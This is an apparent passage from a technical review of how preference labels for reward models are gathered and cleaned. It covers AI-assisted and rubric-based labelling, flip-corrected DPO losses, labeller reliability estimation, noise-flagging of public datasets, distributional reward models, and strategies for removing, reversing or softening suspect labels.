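Permitted use of AI raises a similar problem. To save time, Liu's team had AI models judge many objective answers before the annotators saw them. The annotators still read the answers, but some labels took only ten seconds, which leaves little time to do more than confirm the AI model's verdict. Suppose a person and an AI model each miss 30% of errors. If their misses are independent, only 9% of errors get past both, but if the person always follows the AI model, 30% get past both, even though the two agree perfectly.

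### Labels from written principles

In AI feedback, an AI model compares answers, and its choices replace human preference labels. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published in 2022, is the best-known version. In it, an AI model used a list of written principles, called a "constitution", to judge which answer was less harmful.

A rubric is a more specific checklist, often written for a single request. For the question about the South African president, the items might be naming Ramaphosa, avoiding false statements and getting to the point. An AI judge marks each item, and a program combines the marks.

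Rubrics make it easier to see why an answer won, and AI models can draft them. The descriptions in the Skywork loop included a guideline for each pair, and people who checked 500 of them rated them 4.0 out of 5 on average. Liu and colleagues compared their reward model with LMUnit, which scores answers with rubrics. On RewardBench 2, the larger version of LMUnit did better on factual questions (87.2 to 84.6) and on questions with several equally good answers (90.1 to 81.2), but worse on following precise instructions (54.4 to 66.2). It was also nine times the size of their model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rubrics.

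People still have to decide what matters when they write a rubric. A rubric for summaries of the post about wedding dresses has to put either "essence" or accuracy first, and an AI judge will then apply that decision to every similar post.

Writing a principle down also doesn't guarantee that an AI judge will follow it, as *From Constitutions to Control* found with sycophancy. Frankel and colleagues cite several studies in which AI judges favoured long or sycophantic answers, as people often do. Developers can find such failures by having people check the AI's labels on prompts chosen to expose them, such as those in which the user is wrong. People who share the bias may miss the failure, so these checks need known facts or experts as well as ordinary preferences.

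### Where people are the weaker judges

On some tasks, people without help are now weaker judges than AI models. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors with years of Python experience sometimes didn't know the software libraries a program used. Liu's annotators met prompts that only a specialist could judge, and the researchers thought their only practical options were to pay experts or use AI models with tools.

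Liu's team also combined the votes of all the AI models in its labelling system and tested them as a single judge. The table compares this judge with the team's 8-billion-parameter reward model, which had learned from the human-guided labels:

| Benchmark | AI models voting together | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench (correctness on hard questions) | 87.8 | 80.0 |
| PPE Correctness (answers with a known solution) | 89.6 | 83.4 |
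| PPE Preference (people's votes on Chatbot Arena) | 75.7 | 77.3 |
| RM-Bench (resisting attractive style) | 89.0 | 92.8 |

The AI models were clearly better where an answer could be proved right or wrong. Some of them were newer and stronger than the models in the first-round test, where AI labelling alone added 0.1 points, so that figure probably understates what AI labels can do now. For mathematics and code, it makes little sense to ask an unaided labeller which answer looks correct when a program or a stronger AI model can check the answers.

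The case for keeping people is stronger when the aim is to learn what users prefer. An AI judge can only predict users' choices, and checking those predictions requires asking users. Human labels also improved the AI labelling in the Skywork loop, even though unaided people added little.

The votes in PPE Preference are a poor standard for settling this, however. Voters on Chatbot Arena can favour long or confident answers, as other labellers do, and an AI judge that ignored length would lose points wherever length had swayed the voters. A fairer test would let people check the facts and take their time, show them the same pair again later, and compare AI judges with the choices that stayed the same.

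## How can a reward model be trained on noisy or divided labels?

A developer has to train the reward model on labels that include both mistakes and real disagreements. The developer can adjust the loss for an expected rate of error, give some labellers more weight than others, or remove pairs that look mislabelled. The reward model can also predict a range of opinions instead of a single score.

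Removing pairs with suspect labels is one of the methods better supported by results from trained policies, though it can also do harm. Most of the methods assume that each pair has one right label, so they tend to treat a minority opinion as an error.

### When every label is equally likely to be wrong

The simplest model of noise assumes that chance reverses each label with the same probability $\varepsilon$. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive a loss that cancels such flips on average. If $L$ is the ordinary loss for the label as recorded and $L'$ is the loss for the opposite label, the corrected loss is

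$$\hat L = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L - \varepsilon\,L'}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Suppose labels are reversed with probability $\varepsilon = 0.2$, and the model scores the winning response under the clean label 1 point higher than the other. The ordinary loss is 0.313 if the recorded label is correct and 1.313 if it is reversed, for an average of 0.513. The corrected loss is −0.020 for the correct label and 1.647 for the reversed one. Its average is $0.8 \times (-0.020) + 0.2 \times 1.647 = 0.313$, which equals the ordinary loss on the clean label.

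Without a correction, random flips shrink the gap between two scores but, with enough data, don't change their order. At a flip rate of 20%, a gap of 1 becomes 0.57 and a gap of 4 becomes 1.3. Label smoothing, a common alternative, adds $\varepsilon L'$ where the correction subtracts it. This discourages overconfidence but shrinks the gap of 1 even further, to 0.34.

The correction requires many more labels as $\varepsilon$ approaches 0.5. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the policy's error is at most proportional to $\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of adjustable parameters and $n$ the number of labels. Matching the bound for clean labels therefore takes 2.8 times as many labels at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, 25 times as many at 0.4 and 2,500 times as many at 0.49. At 0.5, the labels are random and the bound is undefined.

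The developer also has to know $\varepsilon$. The table shows the fitted gap when the true gap is 1 and the true flip rate is 20%:

| Assumed flip rate | Fitted gap |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.57 |
| 10% | 0.72 |
| 20% | 1.00 |
| 30% | 1.71 |
| 40% | Grows without limit |

In the last row, the correction subtracts more disagreement than the data contains, so the loss keeps falling as the scores move apart. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning the rate on held-out data, but held-out labels contain the same kind of flips, so a developer who picks the rate that best predicts them will tend to pick no correction.

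*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested both the corrected loss and label smoothing in trained policies, with known flip rates of 10% to 30%. Ordinary DPO on the flipped labels had an average win rate of 40.7% against a DPO policy trained on clean labels. The corrected loss raised this to 45.3%, while label smoothing lowered it to 36.8%. The correction therefore closed only about half of the gap to an even 50% win rate, even though the researchers gave it the true flip rate.

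### Errors that cluster

Real errors are more common on hard pairs and among certain labellers, so a correction that assumes a single flip rate can be wrong for every pair even if the rate is right on average. Suppose that careful people would favour the better answer 90% of the time on every pair, but mistakes reverse 2% of the labels on easy pairs and 38% on hard ones. With equal numbers of easy and hard pairs, the average flip rate is 20%. If the correction is set to 20%, the scores on easy pairs move apart without limit, while the fitted score gap on hard pairs is 0.66 when it should be 2.2.

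*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead estimates the probability that each pair's label was flipped. A pair with a probability of 0.5 doesn't affect training, and a pair above 0.5 can push the model towards the opposite label. The reliability-weighted method also adjusts each pair separately, and most of its correction fell on the labels that the researchers had flipped. Its policies beat those trained with DPO on clean labels 53.4% of the time when 10% of its labels were flipped, and 55.1% of the time when 30% were.

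Undoing the flips can't by itself explain a win rate above 50% against a policy trained on labels that were never flipped. The method may also have corrected errors in the original labels, or helped training in some unrelated way. Another limitation is that the flips were artificial. When a pair has only one real label, a program has to infer a mistake from how people judged similar pairs, and it can't distinguish a sincere but unusual choice from a slip.

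### Learning whom to trust

When each pair has several labels, a program can give more weight to the more accurate labellers. Suppose one labeller is wrong 5% of the time and four others are each wrong 35% of the time, independently. Each vote's weight is the natural logarithm of the odds that it is right, which is 2.9 for the careful labeller and 0.6 for each of the others. If the careful labeller prefers A and the other four prefer B, A is more likely to be the better answer, because 2.9 is more than four times 0.6.

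Nobody knows these error rates in advance, but a method from 1979 estimates them together with the correct labels. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The method starts with a guess at the true preference for each pair, which can be A, B or a tie. It then estimates how often each labeller gives each verdict for each possible true preference. It uses these rates to recalculate the likely true preference for every pair, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

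A labeller's reliability is their average chance of giving the correct verdict across three cases: the first answer is better, the second is better, or the two are tied. The mean was 0.646 for MultiPref's 227 labellers and 0.617 for HelpSteer2's. Someone who clicks at random scores 0.33. Someone who always picks the right winner but never calls a tie scores 0.67, so an average near 0.65 doesn't mean that a third of the choices between two answers were wrong. The lowest scores in MultiPref came mostly from people who had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate.

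The HelpSteer2 dataset doesn't identify its labellers, so Huang's team treated everyone whose rating appeared first in a record as one labeller, everyone whose rating appeared second as another, and so on. The six resulting scores ranged from 0.479 to 0.699. Rating patterns do differ between positions, but each position combines ratings from many people, so the scores don't describe individual labellers.

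The program classed many more pairs as ties than a simple vote did, 29% instead of 12% in MultiPref and 32% instead of 12% in HelpSteer2. The team discarded these ties, then trained policies with DPO, giving more weight to pairs on which reliable labellers agreed. The weighting is mild, since an evenly split pair still counts more than half as much as a unanimous one.

Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests scored by an AI judge, gave these win rates:

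| Labels and policy | Before preference training | DPO | DPO with reliability estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, Llama 3 8B | 36.9% | 43.7% | 46.6% |
| MultiPref, Qwen2.5 7B | 74.4% | 78.2% | 77.1% |
| HelpSteer2, Llama 3 8B | 36.9% | 35.0% | 36.7% |
| HelpSteer2, Qwen2.5 7B | 74.4% | 74.8% | 76.9% |

The method helped in three of the four cases, but in one of those three it only brought the policy back to about where it had started. Dropping the labels that MultiPref's labellers said they were least confident in raised the first DPO result from 43.7% to 45.2%, about half the gain from the full method. On AlpacaEval 2, another AI-judged test, this filtering achieved a much smaller share of the full method's gain once the score was adjusted for length.

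### When a dissenter looks careless

A labeller might catch every factual error but always prefer the shorter of two accurate answers, while most colleagues prefer the longer one. If half the pairs differ in factual accuracy and the other half only in length, this person matches the consensus 50% of the time, the same rate as someone choosing at random. The program would therefore give this person's votes no weight, even on factual pairs, where they are always right.

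So the method can penalise minority taste as if it were error. Huang and colleagues say their "true preference" is a statistical summary and need not be the only correct answer, but their reliability score still falls whenever a labeller departs from that summary. The score would also fall for the one labeller who notices a mistake that everyone else misses, so it can't correct shared biases.

Developers could reduce this problem by estimating reliability only on pairs with checkable answers, or separately for factual and stylistic pairs. Showing people some pairs twice would also help distinguish consistent preferences from random clicking. Huang's experiments include none of these checks, and they measure average benchmark performance, which wouldn't reveal whether a minority had lost influence.

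### What a 48% noise rate measures

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimate the noise in five public datasets:

| Dataset | Labelled by | Samples | Flagged as possibly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's early project) | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
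| SHP (votes on Reddit replies) | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

They used Cleanlab, a program for finding labelling errors. It normally works from a classifier's predictions for examples the classifier wasn't trained on. Cleanlab may flag an example if the classifier is at least as confident in a different label as it usually is for examples that carry that label. A flag therefore means that the classifier's prediction conflicts with the label, and the prediction may be wrong.

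The large differences between datasets may arise partly because Pan and colleagues' reward model scores one answer at a time. This suits HelpSteer, because people rated its answers individually. HH-RLHF records only which of two answers was preferred. SHP also consists of pairs, though it includes each reply's Reddit score. The researchers don't explain how they turned either dataset into labels for single answers. HH-RLHF's training set has about 161,000 pairs, so the 321,600 samples are probably single answers labelled as preferred or rejected.

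A good answer can lose to a better one, and you can't tell this from the losing answer alone. Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, pairs are random, and the better answer always wins. An answer of quality 0.7 still loses 30% of the time. Someone who knew each answer's exact quality but saw only one answer at a time, and guessed "winner" for everything above 0.5, would disagree with 25% of the labels, even though every label is correct. A classifier that had learned nothing would disagree with about half, which is close to the figure for SHP.

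It is probably a coincidence that the 39% flag rate for HH-RLHF is close to the 37% rate at which Anthropic's crowdworkers and researchers disagreed. If both groups made independent mistakes at the same rate, 37% disagreement would imply that each was wrong about 25% of the time. A low flag rate doesn't prove that the labels are good, either. If labellers consistently reward confident mistakes, a classifier will learn to predict those labels and flag none of them. To measure the actual error rate, researchers would need careful people to recheck a random sample of flagged and unflagged labels.

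### Leaving out labels that contradict their neighbours

Pan's team uses the noise estimate to decide how much data its reward model, SelectiveRM, should ignore. The method comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of matching one collection of items to another at the lowest total cost. Here it matches labelled answers to the reward model's predictions. The cost of matching answer $i$'s label to the prediction for answer $j$ is

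$$C_{ij} = \|z_i - z_j\|^2 + \ell(r_i, \hat r_j)$$

The first term measures how much the answers differ in meaning, using a fixed language model's representations $z$. The second measures how badly the label $r_i$ fits the prediction $\hat r_j$.

SelectiveRM matches only a share of the labels to the reward model's predictions, whereas ordinary optimal transport has to match them all. The share is 1 minus the estimated noise rate, and SelectiveRM leaves out the labels that fit the predictions worst. Suppose a data set contains ten similar refusals, nine labelled safe and one labelled unsafe. The model learns to predict "safe" for all ten, so the unsafe label fits none of the predictions well and is left out. After each matching, SelectiveRM trains the reward model on the matched labels and then measures again how well the labels fit its predictions.

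The team turned ratings from the three datasets with the fewest flags into yes-or-no labels and reversed 20% of them. On PKU-SafeRLHF's unaltered test labels, the average squared error fell from 0.089 with ordinary training to 0.057, compared with 0.062 for the best rival method. Most of the improvement came from leaving labels out, since a version that did so without comparing meanings also reached 0.062.

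The researchers also trained two policies with GRPO for 20 steps and had an AI judge score their safety. SelectiveRM raised Qwen2.5-7B's share of safe responses from 72.7% to 74.5% on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and from 21.7% to 26.8% on a set of prompts designed to draw out toxic text. LLaMA2-7B gained 1 to 4 points.

Pan and colleagues criticise older methods for assuming that errors are equally likely everywhere, but their own tests seem to reverse labels at fixed rates regardless of difficulty. A bias shared by most labellers would be harder to detect than these scattered errors, because neighbouring labels would agree. The tests also did not include HH-RLHF or SHP. If the method used the flag rate for SHP, it would ignore nearly half the data, much of which may be correct.

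### Scores with a spread

The methods so far try to recover one right label. Another approach is to let the reward model represent disagreement, as Zhang's team did with its reward models that predict a range of scores. A Gaussian reward model gives each answer a mean $r$ and a spread $s$, and predicts that A beats B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

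where $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve. Means of 1 and 0 with spreads of 1 give 76%. So do means of 10 and 0 with spreads of 10. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that no number of pairwise labels can tell these two cases apart, because multiplying every mean and spread by the same amount leaves every prediction unchanged.

One solution is to also have people judge single answers against two fixed standards, or anchors. Suppose scores are normally distributed, "acceptable" means a score of at least 0, and "good" means at least 2. If 84% of people call an answer acceptable and 16% call it good, its mean score is 1 and its spread (standard deviation) is 1. If 69% call another answer acceptable and 31% call it good, its mean is also 1 but its spread is 2. People choosing between the two would split evenly, but the anchor judgements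 show that the second answer divides opinion more.

The proof is correct, but it may not explain why such models do poorly in practice. Rescaling every score doesn't change the ranking, even if a developer subtracts a multiple of the spread to penalise divisive answers. A more practical problem is that the model has too little data to separate mean scores from their spreads. Fang's team found that, without anchors, the estimated means and spreads were strongly correlated.

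The anchors also bring in outside knowledge. Fang and colleagues had no human judgements of this kind, so they used judgements from a strong reward model or from DeepSeek judges. Each answer got a single verdict of good, normal or bad, which doesn't directly measure how much people differ. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref scored 80.4% on RewardBench, compared with 71.7% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. On a benchmark of people's votes, it scored 58.2%, compared with 59.3% for the ordinary model. The ordinary model wasn't trained on the judge's verdicts, so the comparison can't show whether the spread or the extra information produced the gain on RewardBench.

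Fang's team used PPO to train a 1-billion-parameter model. Performance stayed stable with the anchored reward models, while the Gaussian model without anchors led to overoptimisation. Choosing among samples also worked better when the team penalised answers with a large spread. The team measured quality in both tests with a larger reward model, so it isn't known whether people would have noticed the improvement, or whether the penalty discouraged answers that a minority strongly liked.

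### Ratings from 1 to 9

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the bell curve with a probability for each rating from 1 to 9. The chance that answer A beats answer B is the chance that a rating drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B. Unlike a bell curve, these probabilities can represent an answer that half of people would rate 9 and the other half would rate 3.

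It is less clear whether the reward model learns to do so from ordinary labels. Moving a winning answer's probability to a higher rating, or a losing answer's to a lower one, never worsens the training objective, so winners drift towards 9 and losers towards 1. An intermediate or divided rating can emerge only if similar answers win some comparisons and lose others. The researchers add labels of good, normal and bad, which steer answers towards ratings of 7–9, 4–6 and 1–3 respectively.

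The reward model trained with the new loss was 1.1 to 2.1 points more accurate across the benchmarks than one trained from the same 32-billion-parameter model with the Bradley–Terry loss. The quality labels also made the model's confidence match its accuracy more closely, cutting the average mismatch from 10.6 to 5.2 percentage points. The main experiments test only reward model accuracy, calibration and choosing among finished answers. They don't compare the predicted spreads with actual disagreement, and they include no trained policy.

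### Remove, reverse or soften

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data by training policies on the results. For each of four datasets, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the winning answers and then applied DPO. A separate reward model scored the policies. The table shows two of the ways to find suspicious labels, each followed by removing the pair or reversing its label:

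| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o disagrees: remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o disagrees: reverse | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Most of six reward models disagree: remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Most of six reward models disagree: reverse | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

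Of the 13 methods, only removing pairs by majority vote improved the score on every dataset. Yeh and Li tested five detection methods with both removal and reversal, and removal did better in 16 of 20 comparisons. Reversal did worst on PKU-SafeRLHF, where reversing the labels chosen by a vote of the six reward models roughly halved the score.

It makes sense that removing flagged labels is safer than reversing them. If 60% of the flagged labels are wrong, reversing them all leaves 40% wrong. By Chowdhury's formula, the reversed labels then carry only about 4% as much information as clean ones ($0.2^2$), yet ordinary training gives them full weight. In the Skywork project, where reversing labels did help, people agreed with 92% of the reversed labels, so each carried about 71% as much information as a clean one.

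Some of Yeh and Li's results are hard to explain by label quality alone. Removing only the pairs that all six reward models rejected lowered the PKU-SafeRLHF score to 3.27, while removing those that a majority rejected raised it to 8.48. Cleaning also changed which answers the model imitated during fine-tuning, so the scores don't isolate the effect of preference training. And a policy trained on pairs selected using reward models may score well on another reward model because the models favor similar answers. With GPT-4o as a second judge, the majority-vote policies won or tied 65% to 77% of the time, but counting ties as successes overstates the improvement.

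If people are divided between a short and a long answer about necklaces, discarding the pair means the reward model learns nothing from it about either taste, and average scores can hide this loss. A soft label keeps the division by using the share of people who chose each answer. With three votes for A and one for B, the best-fitting gap between their reward scores is 1.1, whereas a majority label would record only that A won.

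In Fang's experiments, soft labels gave smaller gaps and more realistic probabilities than majority labels, though they didn't always improve accuracy. Policies trained on the majority-label reward model also deteriorated quickly under PPO. But soft labels don't distinguish differences in taste from mistakes. If one person in four misses an invented fact, that mistake is counted in the soft label as a legitimate preference. Soft labels also require several labels per pair.

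### Where to spend the next label

A developer can save money by asking for extra labels only where they could change the result. Suppose each labeller picks the better answer 80% of the time, independently. A majority of three is right on 90% of pairs. If the first two labellers agree, the third can't change the outcome, so the developer needs a third label only on the 32% of pairs where the first two disagree. This gives the same majority labels with an average of 2.32 labels per pair instead of 3, a saving of 23%.

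The calculation assumes that disagreements come from mistakes. When people are truly divided, a third vote produces a majority but doesn't resolve the disagreement. More votes would measure how divided people are, but the estimate becomes precise slowly. With four votes on an evenly split pair, the measured share preferring each response has a standard error of 25 percentage points, and reducing this to 10 takes 25 votes. Asking the first two labellers for their reasons, or showing them the pair again later, may be more useful.

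Choosing pairs to label by the reward model's uncertainty has a similar problem. A predicted probability near 50% can mean that the model was trained on too few similar pairs, or that it has correctly learned that people are divided. Training several reward models on different parts of the data could help tell these cases apart. If their predictions vary widely, there is probably too little data, and new labels should help. If they all predict an even split, more votes of the same kind are unlikely to change much. A shared bias can make all the models confident and wrong, so the developer would still need to check some randomly chosen pairs.
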